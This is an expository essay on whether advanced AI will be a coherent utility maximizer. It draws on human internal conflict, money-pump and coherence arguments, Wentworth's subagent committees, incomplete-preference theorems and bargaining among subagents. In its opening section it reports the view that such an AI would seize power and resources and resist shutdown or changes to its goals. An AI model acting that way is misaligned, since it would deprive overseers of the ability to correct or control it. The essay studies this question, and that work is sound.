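# Human internal conflict as evidence on whether advanced AI will be a coherent utility maximizer

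## The argument from human conflict, and the terms it needs

A person has an internal conflict when they want things they cannot have together, or when they act against their own view of what is best. In a common case, a woman sets her alarm at night for six the next morning because she wants to run before work, but when it rings she turns it off and sleeps until half past seven. She does this most weeks. The outcome is poor by both her evening and her morning standards, because she misses the run and interrupts her sleep, when without the alarm she could have slept through.

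Philosophers have argued over such behaviour since antiquity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* defines weakness of will, or akrasia, as acting freely and intentionally against one's better judgment, meaning one's own view of which option is best all things considered. Plato's Socrates denied that anyone ever does this. The woman with the alarm shows akrasia if at six she still thinks the run is the better choice, but not if she simply changed her mind overnight. Theories of akrasia differ on which of these usually happens.

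The alarm bears on AI because many writers on AI safety expect a very capable AI to maximize a single quantity. As the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) summarizes their view in *There are no coherence theorems*, such a system would probably acquire power and resources and resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals. People look like a counterexample. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) calls humans "a hot mess of inconsistent, self-undermining, irrational behavior", observes that they are also apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, and complains that most work on the danger assumes smart machines will be different. How much the human case proves depends on what "maximizer" and "coherent" mean, and both words have several uses.

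### Preferences and utility

The starting point is a preference relation, which records, for pairs of options, whether the agent holds the first to be at least as good as the second. An agent strictly prefers A to B when it holds A at least as good as B and does not hold B at least as good as A. It is indifferent when it holds each at least as good as the other. The options can be sure things or lotteries, such as a 50% chance of a free dinner.

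Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the agent considers A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, it also considers A at least as good as C.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes such that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. When an act can lead to several outcomes, the agent also needs probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as

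EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, P(o | A) is the probability of the outcome given the act, and U(o) is its utility. The encyclopedia's example is an umbrella. Carrying it leaves a person dry and encumbered whatever the weather; leaving it at home means getting wet if it rains and walking dry and free if it does not. Suppose "dry and encumbered" has utility 5, "wet" 0 and "dry and free" 8. With a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, which beats 5. With a 50% chance it has only 4, and the umbrella wins. An expected utility maximizer is an agent that always chooses the act with the highest such sum.

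As Thornley explains, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if those preferences are complete, transitive, independent and continuous. Independence means that if the agent prefers X to Y, and the same chance of some third thing is mixed into both, it still prefers the mixture containing X. Continuity means that any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed if its probability is small enough.

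"Represented as" matters here because a utility function can fit an agent's choices even if the agent never consults it, and more than one function can fit the same choices. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is probably the fullest popular defence of expected utility in the AI safety literature. It describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows. Suppose Robert accepts every purchase that costs less than $500,000 per life saved, rejects every one above $600,000, and is offered nothing in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 per life both fit his choices perfectly, though he may never have let himself think of a price. The utilities also have no natural scale or zero point, since doubling every utility or subtracting a million from each leaves all the choices the same.

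### The sweetening test

An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Not every agent meets this condition. An agent that has to take one of two options may have no favourite and still not be indifferent. Thornley shows this with a test in which one option is made slightly better.

An agent is indifferent between two options if it prefers neither and any small improvement to one would make it prefer that one. For example, an agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. An agent may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its own long-lost wedding album, but adding a dollar to the egg, or taking one away, may still leave it without a preference. Such an agent has incomplete preferences, meaning that it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent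 between them. If it must choose, it can pick arbitrarily, and an observer who sees only the pick can't tell whether the agent is indifferent or has incomplete preferences.

No utility function can represent an agent that fails the test. If the egg and the album had the same utility, the egg plus a dollar would have higher utility, and the agent would have to prefer that to the album.

### From a slice of pizza to a forecast about AI

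To explain why an agent's preferences should meet any of these conditions, Yudkowsky starts with a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No numbers can represent these preferences, because onion's number would have to be higher than pineapple's, pineapple's higher than mushroom's, and mushroom's higher than onion's.

The diner has a mushroom slice and a dollar. A trader offers pineapple for the mushroom slice plus one cent, and the diner, who prefers pineapple, pays. The diner then accepts two free trades, pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, and has a mushroom slice again but only 99 cents. After a hundred rounds, the dollar is gone. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. The diner has followed a dominated strategy, because they could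 have kept the slice and the money, which they would have preferred. Any of the six possible rankings of the three toppings would have prevented the loss, and the money pump gives no reason to adopt one over another.

An agent can lose through inconsistent exchange rates as well as through cyclic preferences. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. An agent that never loses in this way must trade as if each fruit had a consistent exchange rate with the others, and a set of such rates is already most of a utility function.

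Generalized, this becomes the coherence argument, which Thornley reconstructs as two premises and a conclusion:

1. There are theorems to the effect that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

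Thornley denies the first premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, and dominated strategies are not part of it. Money-pump arguments connect the axioms to losses, but they need assumptions about how the agent behaves when it meets a sequence of offers. These assumptions are easy to grant for the diner's cycle but much harder to grant for incomplete preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?*, for example, John Wentworth recalls his earlier argument that a market of utility-maximizing traders can be impossible to exploit without itself maximizing any utility function.

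The second premise rests on the idea that if a human could spot an inconsistency that works against a superintelligent system's goals, the system could spot it too and would fix it. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence takes too much computation in complicated problems, but he expects any remaining inconsistencies in a very powerful mind to be too subtle for people to see.

An agent that notices an inconsistency in its preferences may still not fix it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions that must hold before an inconsistency changes an agent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to be worth attention, the prospect of loss must motivate the agent to become more coherent, and the agent must be able to alter its own preferences. The woman with the alarm meets the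 first condition and perhaps the third, but her loss on any one morning is small, and she can't directly change what she wants at six o'clock. An AI system might be able to change its own preferences directly. Its developers can also change them by retraining it, and AI Impacts allows that a similar pressure can come from outside the agent.

### Does every agent maximize something?

Another objection is to what people infer from the theorems, rather than to the theorems themselves. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) supposes that we know an agent's whole policy, meaning the action a it would take after every possible history h of the universe. Shah then defines a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so the agent maximizes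 this function perfectly. The same construction works for any policy, so every possible agent is a utility maximizer.

The trick works on the woman with the alarm. If she gets 1 for setting it at eleven and 1 for silencing it at six, she has done exactly what she wanted. The trick also explains away money pumps, at least when an observer has only behaviour to go on. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where they began with less money, but nobody thinks the airline has exploited them, because they wanted the trip. Most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern lotteries, and an observer who sees a single history without chance events sees no lotteries. That leaves transitivity, which the observer can easily satisfy by ranking the history that happened above the rest.

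Shah argued only against inferring that an AI will be goal-directed from the fact that it is intelligent. He treated the likelihood that people will build goal-directed systems as a separate matter. In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepted the reasoning as technically sound but replied that it overlooks how a system will tend to look goal-directed if modelling it as a utility maximizer helps to predict it.

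Katja Grace makes the more developed reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Shah shows that coherence rules out no behaviour, but Grace points out that a consideration can rule nothing out and still make some behaviours far more probable than others. She also argues that coherence concerns behaviour together with the preferences and beliefs that produce it. She pictures two cars in two driveways, with a couple in each. One couple are enjoying sitting there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other's outing go ahead. The cars look the same from the street, but only the second couple have a reason to settle their dispute and drive off.

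She also gives a commercial example. An assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 plan that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays a dollar more than at the start for classes they aren't allowed to attend. That exact sequence is consistent with maximizing some utility function. But if the program values gym access, better memberships and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting something it values, and it or its makers have reason to correct this.

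Grace guesses that an agent that corrected its incoherence would resemble its old self with less conflict. A creature that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones would probably settle on a fixed price of about twelve, and would be unlikely to come to care strongly about one particular sequence of purchases. The corrected agent would also have a stronger effect on the world. Two drivers with different destinations who keep taking the wheel from each other cover less distance in any direction than either would alone. So Grace thinks that pressure towards coherence is also pressure towards goal-directedness.

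Grace's reply and Shah's construction are compatible, since she agrees that a coherent agent without recognizable goals is logically possible, and he never denied that incentives exist. They leave open how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace's evidence on this comes from humans, whom the pressure has evidently not made coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. She qualifies that evidence by noting that computers have quickly done things that took biological and cultural evolution as long, and that social life may have rewarded some apparent incoherence, for instance where hypocrisy is useful.

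### Strong coherence and three other meanings

Whether advanced AI will maximize a utility function is a substantive question only if we limit what the function may range over. Without a limit, every behaviour maximizes some utility function, so people and advanced AI both qualify trivially. In *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod (2023) limits the function to states, where a state is how the world is at a given time. A system is strongly coherent if its decisions are well described as maximizing the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states.

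This definition excludes Shah's function, which assigns utility to acts based on their history. The woman with the alarm can therefore no longer claim that she wanted to silence it all along. A fixed utility function must rank being out running at half past six against being in bed in one way, but she acts on one ranking at night and the opposite one in the morning. Her only remaining excuse is that she learned something new, for example that she had slept badly, because an agent with a fixed utility function can properly change its plan in response to new information. That could explain a single morning, but hardly a pattern she could have predicted from the previous month.

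An agent can lack strong coherence without having any internal conflict. For example, someone who wants to keep a promise cares how a state of the world came about, and a function over states can't capture that. DragonGod holds that neither people nor other animals are strongly coherent and that deep learning is unlikely to produce strong coherence, but labels this view low-confidence speculation.

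Writers also use "coherence" for three weaker or simply different properties. The table gives all four, with a human failure of each.

| Meaning | What the agent does | A human failure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding dominated strategies | Never takes a course when another available one is better by its own preferences | Paying to go round the pizza cycle |
| Strong coherence | Acts as the maximizer of one fixed utility function over states | Ranking the run first at night and the bed first in the morning |
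| Consistent choice | Gives answers that fit together when related choices come up in different questions | Reversing a choice because the wording changed |
| Persistence | Keeps to one goal through long work | Dropping a half-finished thesis for a series of new projects |

An agent can have one of these properties without the others, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the rest. A scientist can spend thirty years on one problem and still choose inconsistently between gambles, and a chatbot could answer a thousand questions about its preferences without contradicting itself but lose track of its task within hours. One commenter on DragonGod's post separates the first two meanings. The commenter suggests that an agent's drives might learn not to interfere with each other, and that the agent might resolve the inconsistencies it cares about most, without needing or wanting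 to become a utility maximizer in every respect, since that would mean changing itself in ways its present preferences oppose. Sohl-Dickstein's description of humans combines several meanings. "Inconsistent" is about choice, "self-undermining" is about dominated strategies, and he adds that people's objectives change over time, which is a failure of strong coherence and often of persistence too.

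### The argument in steps

With the terms in place, the argument from human conflict runs as follows.

1. People want incompatible things and often act against their own judgment.
2. No single fixed utility function over states describes them well.
3. People were nevertheless the most capable general agents in existence before AI, so a high level of general capability does not require strong coherence.
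4. AI systems acquire their motives through training in a way that resembles, in the respects that matter, how people acquire theirs.
5. Greater capability will not remove the resulting conflicts, whether through bargaining among the agent's parts, deliberate self-correction, or pressure from developers and competitors.
6. So advanced AI need not be strongly coherent, and probably will not be.

The first three steps support only the words "need not", and only for agents about as capable as people. The word "probably" depends on the fourth and fifth steps. The second step is also less secure than it looks, because some apparent conflict may just be error. For example, someone who turns off her alarm before she is properly awake reveals little about what she wants.

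People disagree most sharply about the fifth step. Another commenter on DragonGod's post, who expects strongly coherent AI, argues that humans are merely the first species to cross the threshold for building an industrial civilization. A species that has only just crossed it would still carry the habits of its ancestral environment, and its quickest route to a coherent agent would be to build one. If that is right, human inconsistency is evidence only about species that have just crossed the threshold. A related objection is that agents with shifting, conflicting values could build a strict maximizer without changing themselves, whether on purpose or through carelessness. DragonGod replies that nobody knows how to design a competent utility maximizer for the real world. In DragonGod's view, capable systems come from search processes such as evolution and training, and these do not produce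 maximizers.

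## Theory: a committee with vetoes can avoid exploitation without a utility function

A trader can take the pizza diner's money because the diner's preferences run in a circle. In the 2019 essay *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that preferences can be free of circles even when no utility function fits them. An agent with such preferences behaves like a committee of subagents, each with its own goals and a veto over any change. A trader can't lead this committee in a circle, but Wentworth later wrote in *Why Not Subagents?* that it still follows a dominated strategy, because its subagents could do better by making deals.

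### Four pizzas

Wentworth's agent chooses among plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and a pizza with both toppings. It prefers either topping to plain cheese, and both toppings to either alone. It won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni.

A diagram of these preferences has cheese pizza at the bottom, pepperoni and mushroom side by side above it, and the pizza with both toppings at the top. Arrows run from cheese to each single-topping pizza, and from each of those to the pizza with both. The agent prefers pizza A to pizza B exactly when a path of arrows leads from B to A. No path leads from pepperoni to mushroom or from mushroom to pepperoni. Every arrow adds a topping, so no path can return to where it started.

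To repeat the trick, a trader needs a series of trades that returns the agent to where it started. Suppose the agent pays a cent for each improvement. The trader can give it a pepperoni pizza for its cheese pizza and a cent, then the pizza with both toppings for the pepperoni pizza and another cent. After that, the agent turns down every other pizza. It has paid two cents for a pizza it prefers to the one it started with.

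No utility function fits this agent, for the same reason none fits the agent with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. When it has pepperoni, it can turn down both plain mushroom and mushroom plus a cent.

Wentworth's agent's safety from exploitation depends on keeping what it has unless it prefers the alternative. Another agent with the same missing preference might accept any swap it has no preference against. It would trade pepperoni for mushroom, which Wentworth's agent refuses to do. It would then trade mushroom for pepperoni and a cent less, because it has no preference between those either, and end up with its original pizza and one cent less.

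One reader of the essay asked which pizza the agent would take if it had neither and had to take one. If it would pick pepperoni, but would also keep a mushroom pizza it already had, its choice depends on how the situation is framed, and someone has to define how near a pizza must be before the agent counts as having it. Wentworth answered that the preferences leave this choice open and that it depends on some detail of the agent's inner workings.

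### Two members with a veto

A committee of two behaves the same way. The pepperoni member assigns a utility of 1 to any pizza with pepperoni and 0 to any without. The mushroom member does the same for mushrooms. The committee accepts a trade only if neither member's utility falls. The table shows the committee's response to every trade, with the pepperoni member's utility first in each bracket.

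| The agent has | Offered cheese | Offered pepperoni | Offered mushroom | Offered both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese (0, 0) | – | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Pepperoni (1, 0) | Pepperoni member vetoes | – | Pepperoni member vetoes | Accepts |
| Mushroom (0, 1) | Mushroom member vetoes | Mushroom member vetoes | – | Accepts |
| Both (1, 1) | Both members veto | Mushroom member vetoes | Pepperoni member vetoes | – |

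The committee accepts five of the twelve possible trades, and they match the agent's five preferences.

If both members also like money, no series of trades can pump money out of this committee. Every trade the committee accepts leaves each member at least as well off as before, so any series of accepted trades does the same. Ending with the original pizza and less money would leave both members worse off, so no series of accepted trades can end that way. The same proof works for goods other than pizza and for a committee of any size.

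### How many members an agent needs

Wentworth claims that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences don't form a circle. One way to build the committee starts by giving each option a different number, with the higher number going to the preferred option whenever the agent has a preference. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function. For the pizzas, the numbers could be cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3. A higher number does not always mean that the agent prefers that option. Mushroom has a higher number than pepperoni here, but the agent does not prefer it to pepperoni.

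A second list can swap the two middle pizzas, which is wrong in the opposite direction. Each list becomes the utility function of one committee member. The first member vetoes any move from mushroom to pepperoni, the second vetoes the reverse, and both approve the five trades that the agent wants. With more options, we add lists until every pair that the agent leaves unranked appears in opposite orders on two of them. This process always ends, because a finite set of options has only finitely many possible lists.

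The smallest number of members needed to represent the agent's preferences is called the order dimension of those preferences. It is two for the pizza agent, because a single member would have to rank pepperoni against mushroom or be indifferent between them. The order dimension can stay small even when the agent leaves many pairs unranked. For example, ten toppings make 1,024 possible pizzas, and an agent that only wants to add toppings has no preference among the 252 pizzas with exactly five, but ten members, one per topping, are still enough to represent its preferences.

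The number of members matters if we want to treat the committee as a model of a real mind. With infinitely many options, the order dimension can be infinite. One reader used published bounds for random orderings to estimate that an agent with random preferences over all states of the world might need about as many members as the square root of the number of atoms in the world, which would be absurd as a model of a person. Another reader replied that human preferences are far from random, since people mostly care about the features of the world they also use to predict it, and rarely care much about tiny changes. That should make the committee far smaller, though neither reader gave an estimate for actual people.

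### Hidden state and markets

Some preferences seem circular only because an observer can't see everything that affects them. Wentworth imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. To an observer who doesn't know where the traveller came from, the traveller seems to prefer each city to the other.

Wentworth splits New York into two states that look the same from outside, "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia". The traveller wants to stay in the first but go on to Boston from the second. The traveller can't step directly from one New York to the other and has no preference between them. These preferences are path-dependent because they depend on the route. The traveller's memory of the route is hidden state, meaning something inside the agent that its choices can change and that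 affects its later choices. Once the drawing includes the hidden state, the circle disappears and a committee can represent the traveller.

Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. Suppose someone offers $5,000 for five Apple shares. Any shareholder might sell, and the trade looks the same from outside whoever does. If the seller likes to hold gold, the market's demand for gold will probably rise afterwards, and if the seller likes bonds, demand for bonds probably will. The distribution of wealth among the traders is therefore hidden state. Two markets with the same total holdings can accept different trades, so no single utility function over those holdings describes them both.

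Even so, markets are the standard example of a system that is hard to exploit, and they work like a committee with vetoes. Each trader refuses any trade that makes their own holdings worse and doesn't care about anyone else's. The traders never agree to redistribute their wealth, just as the traveller never moves between the two New Yorks. The claim that markets in general have no utility function is less well established than Wentworth's essay suggests. A reader who had surveyed the economics literature with a colleague found no result general enough to support it, and described it as Wentworth's own result, easy to show informally but not yet formally proved.

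Hidden state can also explain away too much. If every possible history counts as a separate state, no state ever recurs, so no behaviour can be circular. The pizza diner who loses a dollar would then be consistent, much as every agent maximizes something in Shah's construction. Wentworth limits this move by separating what others can offer an agent in a trade, such as money, from the machinery the agent uses to decide. If the diner would rather have a dollar than 99 cents whatever has happened before, the trades have left the diner worse off, however the states are labelled.

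### The same idea in economics

Economists had studied agents like this long before. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern conceded that a person may not always be able to decide which of two alternatives they prefer. They mentioned that one could use a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility" instead of assuming that people can always decide, but they did not develop the idea.

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Robert Aumann (1962) developed a parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that does not assume complete preferences. He considered completeness the most questionable of the axioms, even as a standard for rational people. In one of his examples, a person prefers cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the gamble if the chances are reversed. The person may be unwilling to name the exact odds at which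 the gamble is as good as cocoa, and Aumann doubted that rationality requires them to.

Aumann's theory gives such a person a single utility function. If they prefer one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has higher expected utility, but a lottery can have higher expected utility without the person preferring it. This is Wentworth's weak utility function, extended to lotteries. Aumann (1964) reported that one of the theory's theorems was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or if a stronger continuity condition replaces the original one.

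A single function of this kind loses information. Adding the two pizza members' utilities gives 0 for cheese, 1 for pepperoni, 1 for mushroom and 2 for both toppings. These numbers are consistent with every preference the agent has. But an agent that maximized them and also liked money would swap pepperoni for mushroom plus a cent, while the committee can refuse that trade.

In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok kept the information by using a set of utility functions. They assume that preferences over lotteries are transitive but may be incomplete, and that they satisfy the usual independence condition and a slightly stronger version of the usual continuity condition. Under this stronger version, if one sequence of lotteries approaches p, another approaches q, and each lottery in the first is at least as good as its partner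 in the second, then p is at least as good as q.

The prizes must also form a compact metric space. Any finite set of prizes qualifies, and so do all sums of money from zero up to a fixed maximum. The theorem is that the preferences meet both conditions if and only if there is a closed, convex set U of continuous utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

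where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under lottery p. Each function in U acts as a committee member who compares lotteries by expected utility, and the agent holds p at least as good as q only when all of them do. If the preferences happen to be complete, one function is enough and the result is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

Dubra and colleagues left open whether a similar result holds for larger classes of prizes. Leonetti (2025) partly answered this by showing that such a characterization can fail when the set of prizes is uncountable.

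This theorem supplies some of what Wentworth's argument lacked. His essay covered only choices among sure things, and he called the extension to uncertainty a wide-open problem. He hoped to show that any path-dependent system that cannot be exploited under uncertainty is equivalent to a committee of utility maximizers who update their beliefs on evidence. But the 2004 theorem takes the probabilities as given and has no hidden state. It also assumes independence, so it doesn't show that a system must satisfy independence to avoid dominated strategies. Thornley found the same gap in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

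### A representation is not a mechanism

Neither theorem is about how an agent reaches its decisions. The two committees described earlier give the same answers about pizza, although each member of one cares about a single topping and each member of the other ranks all four pizzas, so nobody could tell the committees apart by offering them trades between pizzas.

Lotteries can separate them. Suppose the agent has a pepperoni pizza and someone offers to swap it for a ticket with a 90% chance of both toppings and a 10% chance of plain cheese. The member who cares only about pepperoni vetoes the swap, because the ticket has an expected utility of 0.9 for that member and the pepperoni pizza has a utility of 1. The two members who rank all four pizzas give the ticket an expected utility of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. One values the pepperoni pizza at 1 and the other at 2, so both accept.

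But even complete information about an agent's choices between lotteries does not determine how many members its committee has, so a psychologist could not use it to count the parts of a mind. For example, the topping committee could gain a third member whose utility is the sum of the other two members' utilities. That member would object to a trade only if one of the others did, so the committee's decisions would stay the same. Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when each can produce the other by adding functions together, multiplying them by positive numbers, adding constants and taking limits.

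Incomplete preferences can also arise in an agent with no conflicting desires. In a related theory that Dubra and colleagues mention, the agent has one utility function but has not settled on one set of probabilities. It prefers one bet to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every set it considers possible. For example, someone choosing between two medical treatments may know exactly what they want from the treatment and be unsure only about what each one would do.

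One of Wentworth's readers described a diner who always prefers any topping they haven't tried to the one they currently have. Wentworth replied that a committee could represent this diner if each state recorded both the current topping and the set already tried, which gives twelve states for three toppings. He added that a better model would be a single agent learning what each topping is like.

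### Whether people's parts have vetoes

Wentworth applied the argument to people. He hypothesized that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximizers in most situations, which would give a theoretical basis to the old idea that a person contains many parts with competing wants. He bet that a future AI able to scan a whole human brain and calculate its preferences would find something closer to several negotiating optimizers than to a single one, though he doubted that either picture was complete.

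A reader worried that this proved too much, since people who say the mind has parts usually mean more than that its preferences are incomplete and free of circles. Wentworth replied that freedom from circles is already a demanding condition, and he also gave a reason to expect real parts. He argued that no arrangement of subagents with vetoes will waste resources by going in circles, so evolution can vary the arrangement without introducing that waste, whereas most changes to another kind of design would introduce some. He conjectured that committee-like behaviour will generally not evolve without a committee-like structure. He gave no biological evidence for this, and a single utility function prevents circles just as well.

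Another reader argued that incomplete preferences come mainly from requiring unanimity, not from having subagents. In the reader's variation on the pizza example, one part of a person wants to work and another wants friendship. If the friendship part can sabotage the work whenever friendship is neglected, the person slides from work alone into burnout, leaves burnout for friendship, and prefers having both to anything else. This ranking is complete, so the person looks like a single agent despite having two parts. But if whichever part is in charge grows weaker and loses control to the other, the person cycles between work and friendship. Subagents can therefore produce incomplete, complete or circular preferences, depending on how they interact.

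Wentworth agreed that the structure matters most. He suggested that a part of a person usually has a veto over decisions that directly affect what it cares about, and that this fits people's refusal to trade off things they hold sacred. Another reader thought that brains probably make many decisions by something more like a majority or plurality. Someone else replied that a few parts may be strong enough to block a particular decision, and that the decision looks unanimous if we ignore the weaker parts, but admitted that this was a little handwavy.

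Wentworth's committee has no utility function and is still safe from exploitation, but a mind that weighs its parts' preferences instead of giving each part a veto doesn't have both properties. Suppose each part bids for the action it wants, and the mind takes the action with the highest total. If the weight of each part's bids never changes, the mind maximizes a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, which is itself a utility function. If the weights change with mood or surroundings, the mind can prefer pepperoni at one moment and mushroom at the next, and a trader who is there at both moments can charge it for each swap.

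The woman with the alarm doesn't fit the committee model well either. Suppose one part of her wants the run and another wants the sleep, each has a veto, and both know from experience that she usually turns the alarm off. On a night when the alarm is off, the part that wants sleep would refuse to set it, so she would sleep until half past seven every day and never run. The model predicts this deadlock, which may well describe someone who stays for years in a job they can neither commit to nor leave. But she sets the alarm and then turns it off, so she misses the run and sleeps worse than if she had never set it. Her evening and morning preferences take turns controlling her actions, and neither can veto the other.

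## Theory: would the parts bargain their way to one utility function?

The committee in Wentworth's 2019 essay can refuse trades, but its members never make deals with each other. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that capable members would make such deals. Two members can both end up better off if each gives up a veto that blocks something the other wants, and a committee that has made every such deal acts like a single agent with one utility function. Wentworth came to agree, and in 2023 he and David Lorell set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*.

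### Traders who make side deals

Soares first raised the objection with Wentworth in a conversation about markets, which he later wrote up as a dialogue. In the example, an outsider offers two trades to a market consisting of Alice and Bob. The first would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, so Alice refuses. The second would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob, so Bob refuses. If they accept both, Alice gains two peppers and Bob has as many mushrooms as before. Alice can then give Bob a pepper, which leaves each of them with one more pepper than they started with.

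Forbidding side payments wouldn't remove all such gains. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the market is offered a trade that gives Alice $1,000,000 and takes $1 from Bob, or the same trade with the names reversed. After the toss, whoever stands to lose the dollar would veto the trade. If they agree before the toss to accept either result, each expects to gain almost $500,000.

Wentworth pointed out that utilities have no common scale, so two utility functions don't determine how their owners should split a gain. Soares accepted this. He thought the traders also need some shared idea of what is fair, but that smart traders who value the goods would find one rather than go without the goods.

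Wentworth then argued that the pancreas and the thalamus compete for the body's energy and never make side deals over it. Soares replied that it is no coincidence that AI threatens humanity and pancreases do not. He granted that many existing systems are even worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps, so his objection is compatible with people being badly coordinated committees. It bears on the fifth step of the argument from human conflict, the claim that greater capability will leave the conflicts in place.

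### A change both members want

*Why Not Subagents?* illustrates its argument with two people sharing a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least, but they disagree about the toppings in between.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

They have one pizza at a time and get a few chances to swap it for another. Either can veto a swap. John won't go from mushroom to anchovy, which would take him from 2 to 1, and David won't go from anchovy to pepperoni, which would take him from 3 to 2. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they would accept a direct swap. But if they can only get to pepperoni by first swapping to anchovy, their vetoes leave them with mushroom.

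Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete if there are three options A, B and C such that the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Here A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. The Fabergé egg, the egg plus a dollar and the wedding album fit the same pattern, so no utility function can represent either agent.

To see what a contract can do, suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, someone offers them anchovy, and if they have anchovy, someone offers them pepperoni. With both vetoes in force, they keep whatever they start with. David's expected utility is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and John's is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5.

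Before they know which pizza they will get, John and David sign a contract. John promises not to veto the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If they start with mushroom they now end with anchovy, and if they start with anchovy they end with pepperoni, so David expects (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 and John expects (1 + 3)/2 = 2. They still have an even chance of ending with anchovy, but the contract replaces the even chance of mushroom with an even chance of pepperoni, which they both prefer. It also completes their joint preferences, which now run from sausage through pepperoni, anchovy and mushroom down to cheese.

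### Why the contract needs a random number

The bargain depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose people who start with anchovy always get the pepperoni offer, but people who start with mushroom get the anchovy offer only a quarter of the time. If John and David accept everything, David's expected utility is

½ × (¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3) + ½ × 2 = 1.75

This is less than the 2 he gets with the vetoes, so he won't sign. He would often give up anchovy and rarely gain it.

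Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomize. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of one quarter, which they settle by drawing a random number when they sign. David's expected utility becomes

½ × (¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3) + ½ × (¾ × 3 + ¼ × 2) = 2.125

and John's, worked out in the same way, rises from 1.5 to 1.625. Each gains 0.125. The chance of ending with anchovy is still one half, because John's concession adds an eighth to it and David's removes an eighth. The contract has moved an eighth of the probability from mushroom to pepperoni, and that move is worth one unit to each of them.

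A utility function fits the result whatever number they draw. If David gives up his veto, the ranking is complete. If he keeps it, the only missing preference is between anchovy and pepperoni, and those two can be assigned the same utility. But this holds only if pizzas are the only goods. If both men also like money, David will refuse to swap anchovy for pepperoni plus a cent, and John will refuse to swap pepperoni for anchovy plus a cent. Their joint preferences are then strongly incomplete again, which leaves room for a further contract.

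### The general claim and its authors' doubts

Wentworth and Lorell extend this to any agent whose preferences over finitely many states contain no cycles. If the agent prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them, it can add a preference for C over A and a preference for B over C, each with its own probability. The first makes C more common and the second makes it less common, so some pair of probabilities leaves C as common as before and moves probability from A to B, which the agent prefers.

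They also show that an agent with no strong incompleteness left has a utility function. If we group together options between which the agent has no preference, any option in one group compares the same way with every option in another. The groups therefore form a single ranking, and numbering them from worst to best gives the utilities. So an agent either already has a utility function or could do better, by its original preferences, if it committed itself to a more complete set. Once the agent can make such commitments, only preferences that already give it a utility function are stable.

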